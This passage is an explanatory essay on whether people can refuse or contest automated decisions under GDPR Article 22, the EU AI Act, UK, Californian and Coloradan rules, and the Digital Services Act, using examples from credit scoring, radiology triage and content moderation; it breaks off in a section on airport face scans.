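Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies if there is a decision, the decision rests "solely" on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A solely automated decision may use health data or other sensitive information only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

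The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a general prohibition that nobody has to invoke, although it sounds like an opt-out. This protects people who have never heard of the right, which no opt-out form can do. But the exceptions are broad. Under the contract exception, a person can't stop the software from deciding and can only ask for a human to redo the result. Only the consent exception lets people refuse beforehand.

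### How a credit score became a decision

The CJEU considered the difference between preparing a decision and making one in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender turned down OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

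The data protection authority in Hesse took SCHUFA's side. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU went through the three conditions:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble mentions that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered the concept broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
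2. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health or finances.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The Court concluded that a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, neither the bureau nor the lender would have had to give OQ the information she wanted. The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but generally could not explain the score.

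This ruling is the clearest legal recognition that upstream AI can decide a case before a person reviews it, but it depends heavily on the facts. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. The Court set no threshold for drawing strongly on a score, and a bureau whose customers often lend to people with low scores could argue that its scores are only advice.

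Suppose the scores in the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants had come from a bureau. The lender rejected all 300 people who scored below 50, so their scores were decisions on any reading of the judgment. In the middle band, 150 applicants went to an underwriter because of their scores, but the scores did not determine the underwriter's conclusions. The same bureau's score might therefore be a decision about one applicant and preparation for a decision about another.

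If the lender had built the model itself, there would be no legal gap between companies to close. The 300 automatic rejections would still come under Article 22, because the lender would have made them without human involvement. For the 90 applicants the underwriter declined, the dispute would be about how much the underwriter contributed to the decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require review by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An underwriter who merely confirmed the model's recommendation would not meet that standard.

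### Whether a place in a queue counts

In radiology triage, software may set the order of the worklist without any human involvement, even though a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. The order therefore meets Article 22's "solely" condition more easily than the diagnosis does. After SCHUFA, it is not enough for a hospital to argue that ordering scans only prepares for reading them, because the Court looked at the score's effect on the applicant rather than its place in the procedure.

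The requirement of a significant effect is harder to meet. The European guidelines give decisions that affect access to health services as an example, but a short delay may not qualify. Losing the minutes that triage saved in Chicago would probably not be enough, and the English trial found no significant change in the time to diagnosis. A patient would have a better case if the software missed their brain bleed in a department where flagged scans reach a radiologist hours sooner.

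SCHUFA is also an uncertain guide here because the Court emphasised the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. A hospital, by contrast, controls both the software's use and the queue, and can answer questions about both.

If a court did treat the software's result as a decision, the hospital would need each patient's explicit consent unless a suitable law authorised the sorting, because an X-ray is health data. Patients would then have to opt in rather than opt out. A patient who refused would still wait behind other patients' flagged scans, because those flags are decisions about other people, and Article 22 gives the patient no right to object to them.

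### What a bureau has to explain

Whether something is an automated decision also determines how much a person can find out about it. Under the GDPR, people subject to such decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check.

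The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to Stewart's idea of letting people rerun a system with altered inputs, except that the bureau would report the outcome and the customer would have to trust it.

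A bureau that considers part of its method a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. A country cannot create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. An applicant like OQ is therefore in a much better position than an American one, whose lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against them.

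All of this helps people after they have been scored. It may show them an error worth contesting, but it doesn't let them apply without a score. A patient whose scan wasn't flagged could use this right only if flagging a scan, or not flagging it, counted as a decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains the proposed wording for Article 22. That wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision, in the first paragraph, with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. It would have kept the three exceptions and the right to human intervention where a decision rests on a contract or on consent.

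The more practical change concerned contracts. Under the existing European guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well, so a lender with underwriters on its staff may find it difficult to show that automation is necessary for a loan. Under the Commission's version, an automated decision could be necessary even though a person could have made it. A bank with its own underwriters could then let software reject applicants, provided that it offered human intervention afterwards.

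The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position twice. A draft from February 2026 left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged negotiators not to reopen the article, because the Commission's change could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts.

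They reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a milder amendment that several governments had asked for. The amendment keeps the right in the first paragraph and leaves the three exceptions unchanged, but it restores a passage in the preamble under which automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to make the decision.

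For a loan applicant, this may have much the same effect as the Commission's version. A preamble cannot override an article, but courts use it to interpret one, and the CJEU relied on the GDPR's preamble when it gave "decision" a broad meaning in SCHUFA. A lender could rely on the new passage in the same way. Under either version, a score could still be a decision, as the court found, but it would be easier for that decision to be lawful.

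The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but it still had none four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White does not list Article 22 among the main changes to the GDPR, so the April note is the better guide to what governments want from that article. The existing article remains in force for now.

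### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the same distinction by regulating AI systems as products. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight requirements in Article 14, but gives nobody a right to opt out of those systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but exclude detecting financial fraud.

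A system on that list can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It can qualify by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment, performing a narrow procedural task, or improving work that a person has already finished. The Act's preamble gives file indexing and document translation as examples of preparation, and detecting duplicate applications as an example of a procedural task. The company that supplies the system assesses for itself whether the system qualifies, and must document its assessment before putting the system on the market.

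This resembles the argument that SCHUFA lost, but under the Act, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, however early in the process it acts. A credit score profiles people by evaluating their finances, so its supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification by describing the score as preparation for an underwriter. Software that only checks whether an applicant has attached a payslip might well avoid that classification.

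Software that triages scans usually becomes high-risk by another route, as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to that route. The AI Act is stricter than Article 22 about radiology queues in this respect, because the software's supplier has duties even if no single delay is long enough to count as a significant effect.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law that the Council of the EU has adopted, delays these duties. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so an applicant can already contest an automatic rejection, even though the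 supplier of the scoring model does not yet have the AI Act's duties.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there have no longer needed one of the three European exceptions to automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

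Under British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. This helps with upstream scoring because it draws attention to how much the score had already settled when the underwriter became involved, but the law sets no threshold. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could make the test clearer or weaker. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

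If the software's result were a significant decision, the stricter rules on health data would still apply to the Glasgow patients, and the NHS would need either their explicit consent or a sufficient basis in law. As in the EU, someone would first have to show that a patient's place in the queue mattered enough to meet that test.

### An opt-out that a human reviewer can switch off

California comes closest to a general right to refuse in advance. Its regulation on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) lets people opt out when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision" about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses that already use it this way have until January 1, 2027 to comply. If someone opts out before the processing begins, the business must not start it. If the request comes later, the business has up to 15 business days to stop, and an online lender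 has normally decided well before then.

But the opt-out covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. Section 7001 of the regulation defines the second phrase as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse it, together with any other information relevant to the decision, and
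- have the authority to make or change the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, which would have included many of the scores underwriters see. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the regulator's replies to public comments, records objections to the narrower wording. Some critics warned that influential systems would fall outside the rules because of minimal human involvement, which they said had happened under New York City's law on hiring software. Others pointed out that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, and asked that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

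The agency answered that a reviewer who analyses the output must already devote the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot avoid the rules simply by certifying that it complies. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it addresses only the quality of the review. An underwriter could spend two hours on each middling application and still have no influence over which applications reach them.

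The agency's replies suggest that automatic filtering would still be covered by the rules. Some businesses wanted an exemption for "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. The agency refused, partly because it was unclear what the exemption would include, and noted that the rules would apply if a business used the software to make a significant decision without human involvement. On that reasoning, the definition would cover the decisions on the 300 loan applicants whom nobody looked at, but not those on the 150 who reached the underwriter.

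Even when the definition applies, a business can avoid offering the opt-out. Section 7221 allows it to offer an appeal instead, to a human reviewer who must consider what the customer submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. The customer can then have a person reconsider the result but can't refuse the software beforehand. As with the appeals Huq discusses, the benefit will depend on who appeals and how well the reviewers judge.

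A business could also respond to an opt-out by giving the person's case to an employee who looks at the same score, though the regulation does not guarantee that a human will handle it. If the employee's involvement met the regulation's standard, the business would arguably no longer be using ADMT on that person. The customer would then have opted out of ADMT in the legal sense, even though an upstream score was still in the file.

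The biggest limitation is that the privacy statute behind the regulation exempts personal information that financial companies collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers ordinary applications for personal loans. The statute also exempts medical information that state or federal health privacy law already protects. So although the regulation mentions lending and health care, most people who apply for a personal loan or have an X-ray in California will be unable to use this opt-out. It may still help someone who wants credit for a small business, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers only personal and household finance.

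### Colorado's wider definition and weaker remedy

Colorado's law covers much more upstream AI than California's but does not let anyone opt out of it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as lending, employment and health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do "by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. The governor signed the law in May 2026, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although the state had already postponed the AI law it replaces.

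This wording accounts for software's influence on a person's decision. In the example of 1,000 applicants, Colorado's law would cover the 300 whom the software declined and very probably the 90 whom the underwriter declined with a score in the file. A Californian definition would cover only the 300, even if lenders' data were not exempt.

The business has to tell people that it uses such technology. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. A rejection letter under federal credit law is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. If the letter includes the federal sample's statement that the credit bureau "played no part" in the decision, the business would also need to explain what the score contributed.

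A rejected applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review. Under the bill, the reviewer must be trained, have access to the evidence and have the power to override the decision. The reviewer must also not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its limitations and main factors. For example, an applicant whose file contained a stranger's bankruptcy could have it removed and the decision reconsidered. But the business does not have to correct a score or prediction itself.

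A lender must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill doesn't define that phrase, and the state's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the review right. An underwriter's time costs proportionally more on a small loan, so a lender might plausibly call reviewing one unreasonable. The people with the smallest loans could then have the weakest right to review. They could not sue over a refusal, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

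The bill also excludes many upstream steps. It excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management, as long as they do not materially influence someone's access to or eligibility for a service. A business therefore cannot avoid the bill simply by labelling a consequential filter "workflow". The bill excludes marketing, fraud prevention and content moderation without that condition. As a result, it does not cover two of the six stages of a credit application, the selection for marketing offers and the identity and fraud checks, even if they determine whether someone can apply.

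A hospital would probably describe an X-ray queue as workflow management. A patient could reply that a ranking that delays a cancer diagnosis affects access to health care, and the bill lists "ranking" as an example of influence. But the patient would also have to show an adverse outcome. The definition of that term covers decisions that deny a service or materially restrict access to it. Delay appears there only in connection with worse prices or other "material terms", so a patient who eventually gets the usual report might have no claim.

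### Three cases under these laws

Suppose triage software misses a tumour on an X-ray, so the scan waits with the other unflagged ones until a radiologist reads it. A lender's model rejects an online personal loan application because of a low score, and a social platform's software removes a post seconds after upload. No person takes part in the loan rejection or the removal.

| Law | X-ray left unflagged | Loan rejected | Post removed |
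|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Uncertain, since the delay may not be significant | Applies, usually with a right to human intervention | Probably does not apply, unless the removal seriously harms the user |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties not yet in force) | Usually high-risk as a medical device, but no opt-out | High-risk, but no opt-out | Not on the high-risk list |
| UK data protection law | Uncertain, for the same reason as in the EU | Permits automation, with a right to human intervention | Probably does not apply, unless the removal seriously harms the user |
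| California's ADMT regulation | Exempt in most cases, and a delay is probably not a denial of care | Fits the definition, but federal financial privacy law usually makes the data exempt | Not a significant decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably excluded as workflow, unless it restricts access to care | Applies, with human review if commercially reasonable | Excluded |

The rejected loan applicant has the most rights, but none of these laws lets even that applicant make a lender assess the application without a score. The usual remedy is to have a person reconsider the result. An applicant in the EU could withhold consent if the lender relied on it, but a lender that can rely on the contract exception has little reason to ask for consent.

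For the patient, these rights depend mainly on the effect of a delay. One person can hardly prove that effect, although a hospital can measure it across thousands of scans.

The removal of the post is as fully automated as the loan rejection, but these laws do the least about it. California and Colorado exclude it because of the kind of decision it is, no matter how little a human contributes. Under European data protection law, the user would have to show that the removal had a serious effect. Someone who earns a living from the account might be able to show this, but it is unlikely for an ordinary post. The EU regulates such removals mainly through its Digital Services Act.

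## Whether a user can step outside automated content moderation

Colorado leaves content moderation out of its law on automated decisions, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers it in detail. Under the DSA, people can find out why a platform removed their post, complain and have a person involved in the review, and turn off some personalised ranking. They have no right to use a platform without software screening the posts. People who upload a post, see it or are harmed by it have different reasons to object to this screening, and some may want more of it.

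### The path of a post

Suppose a bystander films a fight outside a bar and uploads the video to a large platform. The man who lost the fight is easy to recognise. On most large platforms, the video goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software turns the video into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of material the platform has already banned, such as known images of child abuse. A match usually leads to removal within seconds. This video is new, so nothing matches.
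2. Classifiers, which are models trained on earlier decisions, estimate how likely the video is to break each of the platform's rules. A high score leads to automatic removal. With a middling score, the platform may demote the video, which means showing it to fewer people, or send it to a human moderator.
3. Moderators work through a queue that also contains posts that users have reported. Platforms commonly order it by how serious the violation seems, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.
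4. If the video stays up, a recommender system predicts how each reader will react to it and places it in their feed accordingly.

Matching and classification are filters, and ordering the queue is triage. However, a report near the bottom may never reach a person if more urgent ones keep arriving. Software also adds labels that change how people see a post. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically.

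TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

The filters also miss posts that break the rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles what eight platforms reported about their automated systems for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a sensitivity, which it calls recall, of 52%, and Instagram reported 73%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos, which is hard to take literally.

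TikTok reported 93.8%, which may be too favorable. Social Media Today gives the same figure for the share of violating content that TikTok's systems handled without human review in that period. If both numbers come from the same calculation, TikTok's total leaves out violating videos that nobody caught.

### Posting without being screened

A bystander can avoid the software by leaving the platform. An author who wants to stay but keep their posts away from the AI needs a person to check those posts instead, because the platform still has to keep out illegal material.

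TikTok's systems removed about 98 million uploads in the EU in six months without human review. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each upload and 800 hours on reviews in half a year, checking all those removals would take about 1,020 moderators. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The checks would therefore require fewer than half of the 2,616 positions it has cut. At a minute per upload, they would require about 2,040 moderators, still fewer than it has cut.

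But that would only cover removals. If an author refuses automated screening, a person has to look at every post, including the harmless ones. We can't tell from the number of removals how many uploads TikTok receives, but if it removes one in 100, it would receive 10.4 billion in six months. Checking them all by hand would take about 108,000 moderators, 29 times its present staff.

Most people who post would probably not refuse automated moderation. If they refused at the same rate as women in the Swedish mammography trial, about one in 600, and those who refused posted as often as everyone else, reviewing their uploads would take about 180 moderators. That would add 5% to TikTok's staff, which a company of its size could afford.

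The comparison with mammography makes refusers look too innocent, though. Spammers and people who post banned material have good reason to avoid the software, as do people who make false benefit claims. A spammer with 1,000 accounts that each upload 100 videos a day would create 833 hours of reviewing every day. To prevent this, a platform could offer the human check only to people who prove their identity, and limit how many posts each of them can submit. That would make the cost of reviewing fairly predictable, but people who need to stay anonymous would lose the option.

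The platform would also have to choose whether to check a post before or after publishing it. If it publishes first, a threat or a stolen intimate photo may spread for hours before anyone looks at it. If it holds the post, the author has to wait, perhaps until the news in the video is old. Holding posts is technically possible. Meta already reviews all Facebook advertisements before publication and holds them for 24 hours, although automated tools do much of the reviewing. The check should normally come first, because it is reasonable to expect an author who asked for a human check to accept a delay, but not to expect this of the people the post might harm.

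Matching against known child abuse images is the hardest step to give up. Without it, moderators would have to view images that software could recognise, and the children in them would depend on a moderator catching each new copy. Some governments also leave platforms little choice but to automate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a few countries where the company has to restrict content automatically and at scale to comply with local law.

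Even if a human moderator reviewed and approved an author's video, the recommender system would still rank it against everyone else's posts. To prevent that, the platform would have to show the video only to followers, in chronological order. Most authors who want an audience would dislike this more than automated screening.

### What an author can find out and challenge

The DSA gives authors rights that start after the platform has acted. Under Article 17, a platform that removes, blocks access to or demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must send the author a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must be clear and specific and must cite the law or rule in question. The statement must also disclose any use of automation in the decision.

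Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Of the five kinds of opt-out, this is closest to asking a person to redo the result, though the DSA does not prevent software from sorting the complaints or suggesting answers. An author who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

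Many authors use these rights. The first and last rows of the table come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The middle row comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the figures in the largest platforms' reports.

| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
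| Complaint to the platform | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, at least in part |
| Out-of-court dispute | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

A platform that reverses 39% of the decisions people complain about is evidently making many mistakes, but its overall error rate is probably lower, because people are more likely to complain if they have a good case. TikTok told regulators that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. It automatically removed about 105 million items in the EU in that period, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

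The out-of-court figure should also be read with some care. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms seldom supply the content behind suspended accounts, so it cannot review those decisions independently. It has to issue default decisions instead, which are little evidence of whether the platform was right.

None of these rates measures how often platforms wrongly demote posts without telling the author, because people don't appeal decisions they don't know about. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and informs the authors. Two hundred of them appeal, along with 300 authors whose posts were rightly removed. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, its reversal rate is 40%. The rate would still be 40% whether the platform had also wrongly demoted 50 or 50,000 other posts without telling their authors.

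Article 17 should prevent this, since it requires platforms to explain demotions as well as removals. The Commission accordingly says that users can challenge "shadow bans", meaning restrictions that the platform has not announced. But if the recommender system ranks the video of the fight low because it predicts that few people will watch it, the platform has not restricted the video for breaking a rule and owes the bystander no explanation. Whether the video was demoted for breaking a rule or ranked low because of a prediction, the bystander sees only that hardly anyone watched it.

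There is also an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Not writing to spammers makes sense, but an ordinary author whom software mistakes for a spammer may not receive a statement either.

Outsiders cannot easily find the missing demotions in public records. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which in early September 2026 contained 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days. The 367 platforms that submitted them had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. However, Maynard notes that most statements in the database come from Google Shopping and concern product listings, so the 43% is a poor guide to what happens to posts.

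The figures for single platforms are hardly more reliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports to the Commission described extensive automation. X reported that practically all of its decisions were manual and made on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. TikTok's report also listed about 259 million actions that the company took on its own initiative under its rules, while the database had 169 million. If platforms give inconsistent totals even for restrictions they acknowledge, the database is unlikely to reveal unacknowledged ones.

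### What a reader can switch off

People can opt out of more automation when they read posts than when they write them. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main criteria their recommender systems use. A platform with several ways of ordering a feed must let people switch between them easily, in the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling for each recommender system.

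Meta let Facebook and Instagram users choose a feed not based on profiling, but people had trouble finding the option and could not keep it on. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the app returned to the profiled feed after the user closed the app. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, added that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The group took Meta to court in Amsterdam shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025.

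The Amsterdam District Court ruled on October 2, 2025 that Meta had broken the DSA. It found that making people choose a feed without profiling again every time they opened the app wore them down and infringed their autonomy, and treated this as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits. The court gave Meta two weeks to start remembering users' choices and to make the option easy to reach where it was not, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands, and the court rejected some of the group's other requests, including one for labels on profiled feeds, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

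Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that Meta had told the court the changes would take six to twelve months. A higher court extended the deadline to the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but shortly before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, and argued mainly that the case was no longer urgent. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (March 10, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It did not consider the lost features, because Bits of Freedom had not made a proper claim about them. Meta still disputes the breach and told the court it would contest it in full proceedings.

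Meta has since also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. That case was still pending in August 2026, when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that, after months of testing, Meta appeared to be following all the orders. Users elsewhere in the EU may not be able to bring a similar case. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves. Fabbri writes that the Commission has not issued guidance on how such a switch should work.

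The ruling is an example of an opt-out that works once somebody enforces it. When a reader switches to the chronological feed, the platform can completely stop using the recommender's output for that reader, because it builds each reader's feed separately. Other readers don't have to wait longer, as patients might if a hospital changed the order of its worklist.

But the new feed contains only what the filters let through. If the people a reader follows upload 100 videos and software removes three, the chronological feed has 97. The reader doesn't learn which three are missing, and only the uploaders can expect a statement of reasons. A demoted video, however, should appear in its normal place in a strictly chronological feed, so a reader who refuses profiling may undo a demotion the uploader never knew about. The DSA doesn't guarantee this, since Article 38 excludes only profiling. A platform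 could rank a non-profiled feed by general popularity and still push some posts down.

Few readers would want to opt out of the filters as well, because they would then receive all the spam and abuse that the software normally removes. It is harder to tell how many want a chronological feed. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have gained, which the court case cannot settle.

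### The man in the video

The man who lost the fight may not have an account, so he cannot protect himself by leaving the platform. He can report the video, and Article 16 of the DSA requires the platform to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The platform must handle these reports carefully and without arbitrary decisions, and tell him if it used automation.

The man has no say in where his report goes in the queue. If software gives priority to posts that spread quickly, a video that has reached only 200 people may wait behind one with two million views, even if the software has no information showing that the 200 include everyone he works with. The DSA gives priority only to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content that national authorities have approved. If one of them takes up his case, he may get an answer sooner. On Snapchat, a person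 would review it, since the platform told regulators that it handles all such reports without automation. But trusted flaggers are a minor part of the system. TikTok reported 120 actions that began with one of their notices in the second half of 2025.

Even finding the right form can be difficult. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta did not give users a proper way to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions. People who report a post also often have to classify the offence themselves, which is hard without legal training.

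If the platform leaves the video up, the man can complain under Article 20, just as the bystander could if the platform removed it. He can also go to an out-of-court body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026. Courthouse News reports that the centre found that platforms repeatedly left up hateful posts and deleted legitimate ones. The man's complaint may succeed only after everyone he knows has seen the video.

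The man might reasonably want a person to handle his report, but he has little reason to want less automation overall. In that half-year, TikTok attributed about 96,000 actions to Article 16 notices and took 259 million on its own initiative. The share that began with a complaint is probably higher than these numbers suggest, because ordinary reports that a video breaks TikTok's rules may appear elsewhere in its figures. Still, people harmed by a post depend mostly on software that acts before they know the post exists.

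Matching is especially useful to him. Once a moderator has removed the video, the platform can add its fingerprint to the list and block new copies automatically. Some services let people fingerprint their own intimate photos and send platforms only the fingerprints, before anyone has posted the photos. If authors could refuse matching, someone could keep uploading the video of the fight, and a moderator would have to find it each time. A platform that let authors refuse screening would therefore need to keep matching mandatory, or at least hold every refuser's post until a person had compared it with earlier removals.

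### Choosing one's own moderators

Some networks let users choose who moderates for them, which may be more practical than refusing moderation. Bluesky, a social network with an open design, has gone furthest. Anyone can run a service there that labels posts and accounts with terms such as "spam" or "rude". Readers subscribe to the services they trust and set the app to hide posts with a given label, show a warning or ignore the label. They can also pick feeds built by outsiders, some chronological and others ranked by an algorithm.

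Being able to choose a labelling service is better for readers than having a single switch. Someone who thinks Bluesky is too lenient about insults can subscribe to a stricter service, and someone who trusts only human judgement can look for a service whose volunteers read every post they label. But a labelling service may use AI to find posts, and may not say so. Many readers will then be choosing between classifiers, or between human moderators who see only the posts a classifier has selected.

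Bluesky also runs its own moderation service beneath these. People who use the company's app cannot unsubscribe from it, although they can adjust some of its labels, such as those for nudity. The company also removes illegal material and serious abuse from its servers, partly with automated tools, and users cannot restore those posts by changing their settings. Because the network is open, someone who objects can move to an app and servers run by another organisation, but that organisation will also need a basic filter to keep out child abuse images and spam.

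The bystander gains less than the reader, because an author cannot refuse a label. A popular service that wrongly labels the video as gore will hide it from every subscriber who has chosen to hide gore. There may be dozens of these services, each with its own appeals process or none at all. The man in the video gains even less. He can hide it from himself, but he was worried about everyone else seeing it, and he cannot change their settings.

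Mastodon, a network of separate servers, comes closer to offering human moderation. Its main feed is chronological, and a small server gets few enough reports that one or two volunteers may read them all. A user who moves there from a large platform loses most of their audience, and if everybody moved, the volunteers would probably need software too.

European courts have begun to consider how much control platforms have over what people see. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Singular*, describes a recent CJEU ruling that a service which uses an algorithm to control how content spreads can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. A German court later applied the test and named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep this protection. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but finds its reasoning about user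 control useful.

This could encourage large platforms to give readers more choice over ranking. It might also make things worse for authors. A platform that loses its protection becomes responsible for what users upload, and the cheapest way to limit that risk is to screen more posts automatically before anyone sees them.

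## Whether a human path can be kept open and used

The Swedish women who refused AI could have two human readers because their clinics still employed enough radiologists. Similarly, some mortgage lenders can assess applicants without a credit score because their underwriters still know how to work through a file by hand. An institution that wants to offer a human path has to maintain five things:

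- notice that reaches people before the AI runs
- a switch that turns the AI off for a single case and also binds outside suppliers
- enough trained staff to do the work without AI
- about the same speed and quality as everyone else gets
- no penalty for asking

These can fail separately. A hospital might have a clear form and a working switch but nobody free to read the scan.

### Declining a face scan at the airport

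At American airports, people may not learn that they can refuse face scans, and can be worse off for refusing, even though the human alternative is very simple. At security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses cameras and software to compare a traveller's face with the photo on their identity document. If the traveller declines, an officer compares the two by eye. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) advises saying "I'd prefer a standard ID check." According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, anyone can refuse at these checkpoints, but most non-citizens cannot refuse at US border checkpoints.

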